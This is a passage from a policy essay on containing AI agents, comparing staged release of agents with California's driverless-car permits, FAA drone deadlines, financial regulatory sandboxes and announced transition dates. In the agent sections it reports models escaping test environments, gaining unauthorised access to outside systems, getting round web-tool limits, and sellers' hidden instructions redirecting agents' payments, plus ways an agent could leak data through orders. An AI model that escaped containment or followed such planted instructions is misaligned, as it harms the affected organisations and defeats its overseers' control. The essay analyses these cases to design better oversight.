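Tomašev and colleagues want to keep agent markets separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. But a fully sealed market would be useless to outsiders, and every channel that makes it useful is also a possible way out. They call this the leakage problem. As a compromise, they propose a permeable sandbox in which the operator defines, monitors and controls every channel.

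The purchasing agent shows how hard the compromise is. Suppose each order has a delivery note of up to 200 characters. Customers want the note so they can write instructions like "leave it with the neighbour at number 12", but it also has room for a password, a card number or instructions to another agent. The operator could replace the note with a menu of eight delivery options, which carries only three bits of information per order. At four orders a month, an agent would then need 18 orders, or more than four months, to leak a 16-digit card number through the menu. But customers could no longer write their own delivery instructions, and an agent could still encode information in which product it buys, how many, and when.

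Harmful instructions can also enter the domain through the product pages that agents have to read. Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb from other security researchers that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate or change things outside. Removing any one of these greatly limits the damage. A purchasing agent appears to need all three, since it reads sellers' pages, knows its customer's address and places orders. But the job can be split between two programs, one that reads the pages and returns only a price, a size and a stock number, and another that places the order without seeing the text. A dishonest seller could still lie about the size, but could no longer give instructions to the program that places the order.

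The person who approves an agent's actions is also a channel. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. Even an honest agent usually writes the explanation that the reviewer reads. Podala Narasimha lists other risks that remain with all the layers in place. An agent can take a permitted action that is unwise, or write a misleading summary of what it found. Everything it reads may also go to the company that runs the model, because the agent can't work without that connection.

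Tomašev and colleagues conclude that people will have to build and compare several market designs, starting with narrow and well-defined uses. This supports opening the domain in stages, because nobody can determine by theory alone which channels are safe to open.

### How operators widen a boundary

Software companies already move programs through separate environments. Engineers write and try them in development, test them again in staging, a close copy of the live system, and then release them to production, where customers depend on them. Podala Narasimha gives agents different permissions in each environment.

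| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to adopt it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to a person | Only with approval |
| Delete something | Only with approval | Only with approval | Forbidden |

The agent gets into the live system at once, but mostly to read and propose changes, whereas the invented timetable for the purchasing agent keeps that agent away from real sellers for ten months. Letting an agent propose changes early is useful because every proposal that a person accepts or rejects is evidence about its judgement on real problems. But early reading also exposes the agent to hidden instructions and private data, so Podala Narasimha removes passwords and personal details from logs before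 the agent sees them. The table has no dates, and no rule for when an action that needs approval should become automatic.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a boundary more formally, as an "operational envelope" with five parts: the actions an agent may take, the topics it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. In the paper's example, an agent that checks a financial company's customers may flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but may not approve loans. It deals only with money laundering, identity checks and sanctions, and must never tell customers that it has reported them. It acts alone within these bounds and passes uncertain cases to a person.

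The fifth part has four levels. At the first, an agent only suggests actions. At the second, it plans work for approval. At the third, it carries out work and refers doubtful cases, and at the fourth, it acts alone and reports afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal require more tests and a higher pass mark at each successive level. A certificate then records whether one version of the agent was approved, approved with conditions, or rejected.

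An agent complies only if every step of its work stays inside the envelope. If each step independently has a 99.9 percent chance of complying, a task of 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of complying throughout. A regulator that set a pass mark for each step could therefore approve an agent that breaks a rule in most of its long tasks.

The certificate's value also depends on the quality of the tests. Tuan and Sanyal used software to write 1,800 test scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios based on a structured description of each industry covered 48.3 percent of the requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for scenarios based on imaginary users. The advantage over asking a model for scenarios was no longer statistically significant after their correction. Even the better method left about half of the requirements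 untested, so passing would be little evidence that an agent meets those requirements.

Tuan and Sanyal's most useful evidence may be a small case from a Vietnamese bank. They ran an agent in shadow mode, where it checked new customers against sanctions lists alongside the real work but made no decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list because a setting dropped the accents when converting Vietnamese names. Test data with invented English names could never have revealed this fault. Shadow mode made it possible to test the agent on real names without its mistakes affecting anyone.

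### What simulated markets have taught

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market in which assistant agents buy on behalf of customers and service agents sell on behalf of businesses. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025), Microsoft built it with Arizona State University and published the code. Earlier research had mostly tested single agents or isolated deals, but *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) set out to study a whole market, from the search for a seller to the payment. The first experiments used about 100 customers and 300 businesses.

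The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. In a real market, sellers would soon notice and spend their money on faster replies. A test of one agent with one seller couldn't have revealed this, because the first offer would have been the only one.

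A simple remedy might be for the market's operator to collect offers for ten seconds and show them all together in random order. No developer could impose that rule on the market alone, which supports Tomašev and colleagues' case for designing agent markets on purpose. The rule may not be enough if agents also favour the first offer in a list, but the operator could test that in the same simulation before involving any real shop.

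The researchers also had some sellers use manipulation, from fake credentials to hidden instructions. Several models sent all their payments to the dishonest seller when it used hidden instructions, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. The models are from 2025, so the individual results are out of date. The variation between models matters more for policy, because a boundary that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for another in the same market.

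Venues where agents meet without such a design have not stayed separate. People could read Moltbook, the social network for agents, and many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as the agent that deleted a researcher's email. These agents often had access to their owners' files and accounts, so a post on Moltbook could affect things well beyond the site.

Agents have also created a venue where nobody intended one. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed an incident on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki. A group called Nightingale Collective had found about 18,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the site as a message board during a web research task. In the earlier grid of agent economies, this venue was emergent and highly permeable. Each agent could look harmless on its own, like a purchasing agent whose single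 order helps empty a shop's shelves.

### Agents outside their limits in 2026

The companies that build the most capable agents had trouble containing them during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

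According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its models got onto the internet because of a configuration mistake in another company's test environment. In a separate incident that August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In both cases, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their capabilities.

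Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate doesn't carry over directly to a shopping agent, because these runs were hacking tests with the safeguards removed. One in 47,000 would be an excellent rate for mistaken orders of screws, but it is a poor one for break-ins, because even a rare failure can matter a great deal when the agent is capable.

Anthropic later identified two recurring problems in the models' behaviour. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The first problem matters for any plan that starts agents in simulations, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to be careful and may treat real companies as part of the exercise if the wall fails. Designers could reduce this risk by telling agents to behave as if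 every system were real. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares these cases with one involving Google's Gemini, which reportedly stopped after gaining unauthorised access. It concludes that testing a highly capable agent can itself be dangerous, and that nobody can infer safety from the model or the sandbox alone. This seems right. The first stage of a release schedule, a sealed test, usually has the fewest rules, as in the invented timetable, where the simulated shop has no cap on volume. For an agent that might find flaws in its enclosure, that stage needs outside monitoring and a way to shut the agent down.

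Less serious cases were more varied. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents also breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required payment or a key, and got round limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

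The submitted form is the most relevant case for ordinary agents because submitting it didn't require an escape. An agent allowed to visit a website can usually also press the buttons on it. A gateway that only checks addresses would let the form through, so the gateway also has to distinguish reading a page from sending something to it.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues went further and called for models capable of hacking to be offline by default, according to Kervin (2026) in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*. This would prevent many accidents during tests, but it would also bring back the leakage problem in another form, because offline tests provide little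 evidence about how an agent behaves online, and somebody will eventually have to connect it.

### What governments now recommend

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight of it. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work after an incident. A release schedule could adopt the same rule. If an agent escaped during one stage, the regulator would not open the next stage without evidence that the wall had been repaired, even if the developer had since improved the agent.

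Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, developed guidance on containing AI agents, and Canada's national AI safety institute published it. The university's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook for keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reported on 4 December that the recommendations cover both restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong. Limiting the damage means planning for some walls to fail, which is sensible after the events of 2026.

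Other official advice is similar. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments that agents are often best used for narrow internal work with limited permissions, while public servants make the final decisions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the Canadian version of joint guidance from agencies in five countries. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarises that joint guidance as advice to start with low-risk tasks and avoid broad or unrestricted access.

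All of this is confinement by individual organisations. The Canadian playbook lets each organisation adapt the measures to its own level of risk, which is practical because a bakery and a hospital don't need the same boundary. But two hospitals could follow the playbook and still set very different boundaries for the same agent. Before a government could announce a common date for widening them, it would have to specify the boundary, down to the permitted actions, channels and budgets.

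## What happened when driverless cars, drones and financial firms were confined first?

Regulators of cars, aircraft and finance already write boundaries in that much detail, and some have spent more than a decade widening them. California's permits for driverless cars carry no release dates, whereas Congress wrote one for American drones into law. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try new products on a limited number of real customers.

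### California's permit ladder

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and can take over at any moment, and then with nobody at the wheel. After both phases, it may apply for deployment, which means commercial service. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase, and vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) must cover 500,000. A truck maker therefore needs a million miles in all, and up to 400,000 of them may come from other jurisdictions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

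A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in five days. That is also too few miles to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers, who have about one injury crash every 265,000 miles in the cities studied by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company.

The harder requirement is the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies must describe how their evidence supports the argument but need not hand over all the evidence. The DMV does not prescribe a single standard because it knows of none that covers the whole field. Much therefore depends on how well its staff can judge a safety case that the applicant wrote.

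The department also no longer has companies report every disengagement, meaning every time the automation was switched off during a test. It dropped these reports because they mixed routine and precautionary handovers with real failures. A company's record could also look better if its test drivers intervened too late. Companies now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck.

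California's new rules let the department restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles may drive, without suspending its permit. Driverless heavy trucks may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and charging stations. Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The state can therefore reduce the permitted area temporarily, which a list of release dates doesn't allow for.

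The phased rules limit where driverless cars can operate, but the cars have shared ordinary streets with cyclists and pedestrians since the first tests, without reserved lanes. In the first phase, a safety driver protects other road users in place of physical separation.

Besides DMV approval, a robotaxi company needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, so in practice the slower regulator determines when the company can start service in a new area. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules did not change the commission's separate requirements. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the DMV approved the areas in Waymo's latest expansion in 2025 and the commission approved them in August 2026.

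### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. By September 2026 Waymo served 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

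Waymo also admits customers in stages. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it began by gradually admitting people from the tens of thousands who had signed up. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week, across five areas including Los Angeles and Nashville, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). In November, it enlarged its San Diego service area by 80 percent, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026).

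Waymo doesn't use all the permission it has. California's August approval covered Sacramento and all of Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, but Maxwell reported that the company would expand gradually. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations phase systems in without a compulsory schedule. But Waymo is only one company, and another with the same kind of permits had a very different result.

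### How safe Waymo's cars have been

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three where human drivers would have had 58.

The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. The conclusion doesn't depend on this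 last correction, since without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to about 74 percent.

In a separate check, IIHS researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

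| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% (small sample) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |

The two sets of percentages cover different years and types of crashes, which may explain part of the gap in San Francisco. Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A company that expands into a city with worse drivers can therefore report a bigger improvement without changing its cars.

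Waymo's advantage over the benchmark also varied by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, where the benchmark predicted 404, and 88 rear-end crashes, where it predicted 169. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind IIHS's announcement, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. The remaining danger therefore comes partly from other drivers, whom a permit for Waymo cannot control.

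These results leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and provide almost no evidence about snow. Waymo included five metropolitan areas, so most of the newer cities are missing. The data cover too few miles to compare deaths separately. The figures also combine many versions of the software. About four fifths of the miles were driven after 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent versions, but a fault introduced in May 2026 would barely affect it.

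Nobody can make the same check for most other companies, because only Waymo among them volunteers its driverless mileage. California's 2026 rules should help, since they require companies to report miles travelled. IIHS's researchers also had to read and judge each crash description, a method that *Rise of the machines* calls unsustainable as fleets grow.

Waymo has had recalls despite its good average record, though a recall of driverless cars usually means a software update. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move while being towed at an odd angle. Waymo recalled 444 cars. Later recalls followed a crash into a utility pole and a series of collisions with gates and chains.

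In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. Waymo updated the software, but the school district in Austin reported more violations afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry in January 2026. The same month, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. School buses make up a tiny share of traffic, so a system can be much safer than people on average and still handle an important situation like a stopped school bus badly.

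### Cruise's suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had also reached driverless deployment in California. On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed.

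On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software had classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe response after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had not shown DMV officials the part of the video that showed the dragging, and they had learned about it from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video, but that connection problems had interrupted it and the employees had not mentioned the dragging.

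Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The reversal came eleven weeks after the commission had granted its widest permission. Cruise had met every requirement, so the permits had not ruled out a serious failure, but they let the state respond quickly. If the state had followed a timetable without that power, Cruise's service could have kept growing while officials argued about the video. The case also shows how much an evidence gate depends on the applicant's honesty, because the operator usually holds the best evidence about its own failures.

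It is still unclear whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's on average. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo from 2021 to 2024, but it had no mileage data for Cruise. The regulators reasonably reacted to one terrible crash and a breakdown of trust, rather than to a comparison of crash rates.

### Drones and the missed date

American drones began with much stricter separation. Pilots must normally see and avoid other aircraft, which a drone with nobody on board can't do. Authorities therefore kept drones in segregated airspace, blocks of sky closed to other traffic, or approved operations one at a time. In December 2014, air traffic controllers still had to keep drones apart from other aircraft, according to *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hampton, 2014), testimony from the office of the transport department's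 inspector general.

Congress had ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, to change this. The 2012 law, as published by the FAA, required a plan for safe integration of civil drones "as soon as practicable, but not later than September 30, 2015". It also ordered the FAA to designate permanent areas in the Arctic where small drones could fly day and night. Few aircraft fly there, which made the Arctic a sensible place to start but also means that flights there reveal little about how drones would perform near a busy airport.

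By December 2014 the FAA had completed nine of the law's 17 steps, most of them late. It had chosen six test sites more than a year late. Hampton told Congress that the FAA would miss the September 2015 deadline, mainly because important technology and rules did not exist. Drones had no mature way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and their radio links could fail. A committee had worked for more than nine years without agreeing on minimum performance standards. The software that controllers used for high-altitude flights could not properly handle drone flight plans.

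Congress's deadline could not ensure that the missing technology would be ready in time. The meaning of "full integration" was also unclear, so people could have disagreed about whether the FAA had met the deadline even if it had finished every step.

The FAA had done little to learn from the flights it allowed. It had no process to ensure that operators reported all incidents, and it could not get detailed data from the Defense Department, which had the most experience. Hampton's office also recommended that the FAA decide what research it needed from the test sites. Confinement can make early flights safer without such data and planning, but regulators can't use it to learn when to widen the boundary unless somebody decides beforehand what to record.

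When the date arrived, the FAA had a draft rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) and had granted more than 1,700 exemptions to commercial operators, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FAA looks to 2016 for drone rules* (2015). Hampton had counted only seven exemptions in December 2014. In about nine months, case-by-case exemptions had become the main way for commercial operators to gain access to the airspace. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2015) quoted an FAA spokesperson as saying that integration would have to be incremental. A photographers' lawyer replied that the technology was growing exponentially.

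The rule for small drones took effect in August 2016, two years after the date set in the law. It allowed routine commercial flights, but the operator had to keep the drone in sight. Longer flights, including most deliveries, still need a waiver. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The FAA expected more than a million commercial drones by the same date. One waiver can cover many drones, but the contrast suggests the exception remained narrow.

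The FAA also took a phased approach to drones that included a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020, according to its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A later programme, BEYOND, entered its second phase in August 2026 with room for up to eight new participants, as AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reported.

In 2024, Congress set another deadline. It gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule for flight beyond visual line of sight, and 16 months from the proposal's publication to finish it. The proposal was due in September 2024 but did not appear until 7 August 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), which moved the final deadline from January to 7 December 2026. The FAA missed that deadline too (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The rule had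 been under White House review since 10 July.

One disagreement is over whether drones or crewed aircraft should adapt. Most waivers rely on a receiver that picks up the position signals many crewed aircraft broadcast. Some gliders, crop dusters and helicopters don't broadcast, and under the proposal they would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. AOPA, a pilots' association, wants drones to detect every aircraft, with or without a signal. GAO reports that if every drone broadcast its own position, the signals could saturate the radio frequencies. A method that works for a few drones in a trial may therefore fail with a million.

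Drones were confined and had a set date, as in the proposal for AI agents, but the date required the regulator to write rules and did not lift the restrictions automatically. If it had, drones would have entered busy airspace in September 2015 without reliable collision avoidance. Missing the deadline was probably safer, although it left companies planning around a date that the government could not meet.

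### Sandboxes for financial firms

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product on real customers, usually with limits on the number of customers and the length of the trial. It has little in common with the sealed computing environments, also called sandboxes, that engineers use for agents. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. A firm with a new way to send money abroad, for example, might serve 500 customers for six months and promise to refund any losses.

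The FCA can give a firm a restricted authorisation, advise it on how the rules apply, or waive some of the FCA's own rules. To qualify, the firm must show that its idea is new, might benefit consumers, and is ready to test. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds, and 41 of those went on to testing.

In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA said that about 90 percent of the firms that completed tests in the first round had continued towards a wider launch, and that at least 40 percent had received investment during or after their tests. These figures have no comparison group, and the FCA accepted only about a third of applicants and looked for promising ones, so many might have succeeded anyway. If strong applicants raised money 40 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent, a regulator that admitted only strong applicants would seem to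 double the success rate even if it had no effect.

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2024) dealt with much of this selection bias. Because firms entered the sandbox in successive rounds, the study could compare those already in it with similar firms that had not yet entered. Entry raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15 percent and made the firm about 50 percent more likely to raise any. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. The effect on funding was larger for small and young firms, about which investors knew least.

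Some bias may remain, because a firm can choose to apply when it is about to look for investors. The economists think the effect arose because the sandbox reduced regulatory costs and gave investors better information. But if investors treated admission as a mark of quality, requiring every firm to enter would shrink the advantage, because admission would no longer distinguish one firm from another.

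The results are also weak evidence of how customers fared. Funding and survival benefit a firm, but it can raise plenty of money and still sell a bad product. To inform a confinement policy, a study would have to compare the complaints and losses of sandboxed firms' customers with those of other firms' customers.

*Building FinTech Ecosystems* (Buckley, Arner and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of the benefits come from innovation hubs, offices where firms can ask a regulator how the rules apply to them, rather than from the formal trials. If that is right, a government could get much of the benefit by advising developers of agents, without confining the agents.

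The main difficulty in applying this evidence to agents is that the sandbox loosened a restriction. A British firm usually can't sell a regulated financial product without authorisation, so it enters the sandbox to start sooner. Most software agents can already be sold without a licence. A compulsory domain would delay them, so it might make it harder for their developers to raise money, even though the sandbox helped financial firms do so.

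The FCA also found that its permission was sometimes not enough. Several firms in the first two rounds had trouble opening bank accounts, which some needed to operate. Similarly, a regulator could allow the hypothetical purchasing agent to buy from every shop in a region, and the shops could still block it.

The EU's AI Act, which applies the idea to AI, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In a sandbox, a developer can build and test a system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision before putting it on the market. If the developer follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine the developer for breaking the Act, but the developer must still pay for any damage to other people.

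Spain started early. It chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, then published guides based on the results. Many other countries were behind schedule, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline to August 2027, so there is no study of AI sandboxes yet to compare with the British research. As with the drone rules, the deadline applied to work that governments had to do themselves.

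### What carries over to software agents

California's approach to boundaries would also suit AI agents. Its regulator can reduce the number of cars or keep them off the road in fog without shutting down the company. A regulator of purchasing agents could lower their spending cap or bar them from buying one kind of product while it investigated a fault. The Cruise case shows why the regulator would also need a way to suspend an agent completely, and a source of information other than the developer.

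Limits on numbers are harder to transfer to AI agents. Waymo took about six years to expand from Phoenix to 14 cities, partly because each car has to be built, kept in a depot and maintained. The slow expansion gave regulators time to watch. A developer can start 100,000 copies of an agent in an afternoon for little more than the cost of computing time. A cap on orders or spending at the gateway would therefore work better than a cap on copies.

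It is also much easier to confine a car to a city than a purchasing agent to a market. Anyone on the street can see a Waymo car outside its area, and in 2014 American pilots reported about 25 sightings a month of drones or model aircraft near their planes. An unauthorised purchasing agent may look like an ordinary customer with a web browser. A regional limit would depend on checking customers' addresses and sellers' registrations, and an enrolled seller could still pass an order to a supplier abroad. But closing part of a market could be faster than closing part of a city, because cars need time to drive out of an emergency zone, while a gateway can refuse every new order to a dishonest seller at once.

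Identical software already causes simultaneous failures on the road, as when the two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck. A larger example came in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that the requests piled up and cars stood still in the streets. Agents that send doubtful purchases to human reviewers could cause the same kind of queue.

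An update reaches every car at once, so it can spread a new fault as easily as a repair. The school bus violations show that even a repair may not work the first time. For agents, a regulator could require each new version to begin with a small share of users, whatever stage the previous version had reached. In the purchasing agent's regional market, 1 percent of users would place about 16,000 orders a month. If one order in 1,000 normally led to an upheld complaint, the regulator would expect about 16 upheld complaints a month. A version that doubled the rate would produce about 32, enough to stop the update before it reached the other 99 percent of users.

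Road regulators also have decades of police records on human crashes, so researchers can compare Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers. Nobody keeps a similar record of how often people order the wrong screws, pay too much or fall for a dishonest product page. Without one, a regulator couldn't tell whether an agent with one upheld complaint per 1,000 orders was better or worse than the people it replaces. Before the first real customers enrol, the regulator would need to measure how often people make the same mistakes when they shop for themselves.

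## Do announced transition dates hold?

With its drone deadlines, Congress required a regulator to finish writing rules. More often, an announced date is a deadline for companies or the public to switch from one thing to another. Governments have set such dates for roads, fuels, chemicals and broadcasting. Some of these switches happened at the planned hour, while others happened years late or never.

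### Nine transitions compared

CFCs are gases, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty that restricts them. Positive train control brakes a train automatically when its driver fails to. Advertisers use third-party cookies, small files stored in a web browser, to follow people from site to site. Engineers designed IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, because the old system was running out of addresses.

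| Transition | First announced date | Outcome | Who had to comply | Substitute? | Where the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand driving, Sweden | 1967 (set in 1963) | Kept: 3 September 1967 | 8 million people, 2 million vehicles | Yes | Every road |
| CFCs, industrial countries | Half by mid-1998 (set in 1987) | Brought forward: near-total ban from 1996 | A few producers, many industrial users | Partly at first, later yes | Factories and customs posts |
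| Leaded petrol, EU | 1 January 2000 (set in 1998) | Nearly kept: a few members had temporary exemptions | Refiners and fuel sellers in 15 countries | Yes | Refineries and filling stations |
| Analogue television, US | 31 December 2006 (set in 1997) | Slipped to 12 June 2009 | About 1,800 full-power stations and their viewers | Yes, but old sets needed a converter | Transmitters |
| Positive train control, US | 31 December 2015 (set in 2008) | Slipped to December 2020 | About 40 railways | Not one that worked across railways | Tracks and locomotives |
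| Zero-emission quota, California | 2 percent of 1998 sales (set in 1990) | Dropped in 1996; later quotas weakened | Seven carmakers | Only costly cars with a short range | New-car sales in the state |
| Third-party cookies, Google Chrome | Early 2022 (announced in 2020) | Postponed three times, dropped in 2024 | Google itself; millions of websites affected | Disputed | Inside the browser |
| Carbon emissions of new cars, EU | Zero from 2035 (set in 2023) | In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90 percent cut instead | Carmakers selling in 27 countries | Yes, electric cars | New-car sales |
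| IPv6 | None for the internet as a whole | About half of Google's users after 30 years | Every network operator | Yes, but incompatible with the old system | Nowhere |

These cases are famous partly because of how they ended, so the three good results out of nine can't be used to estimate how often announced dates hold. The cases do show that having few parties to regulate doesn't guarantee success. California could not hold seven carmakers to a quota, although Sweden changed the habits of eight million people on time. Easy enforcement doesn't guarantee success either, since Google abandoned its plan to block third-party cookies even though it could have done so with a single update to its own browser.

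A working substitute seems to matter more. Sweden, the CFC treaty and the petrol ban all had one in time, but California's carmakers and the American railways did not. American television's transition ran late even though a substitute was available.

The deadlines for ending CFC use are unusual because countries moved them earlier. In 1987 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve production and use by the late 1990s. In 1990 they decided to end both by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved that date to 1996, with small exceptions such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010. Chemical companies had by then found substitutes, and a company that sells a substitute can profit from an early ban.

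### Why Sweden kept its date

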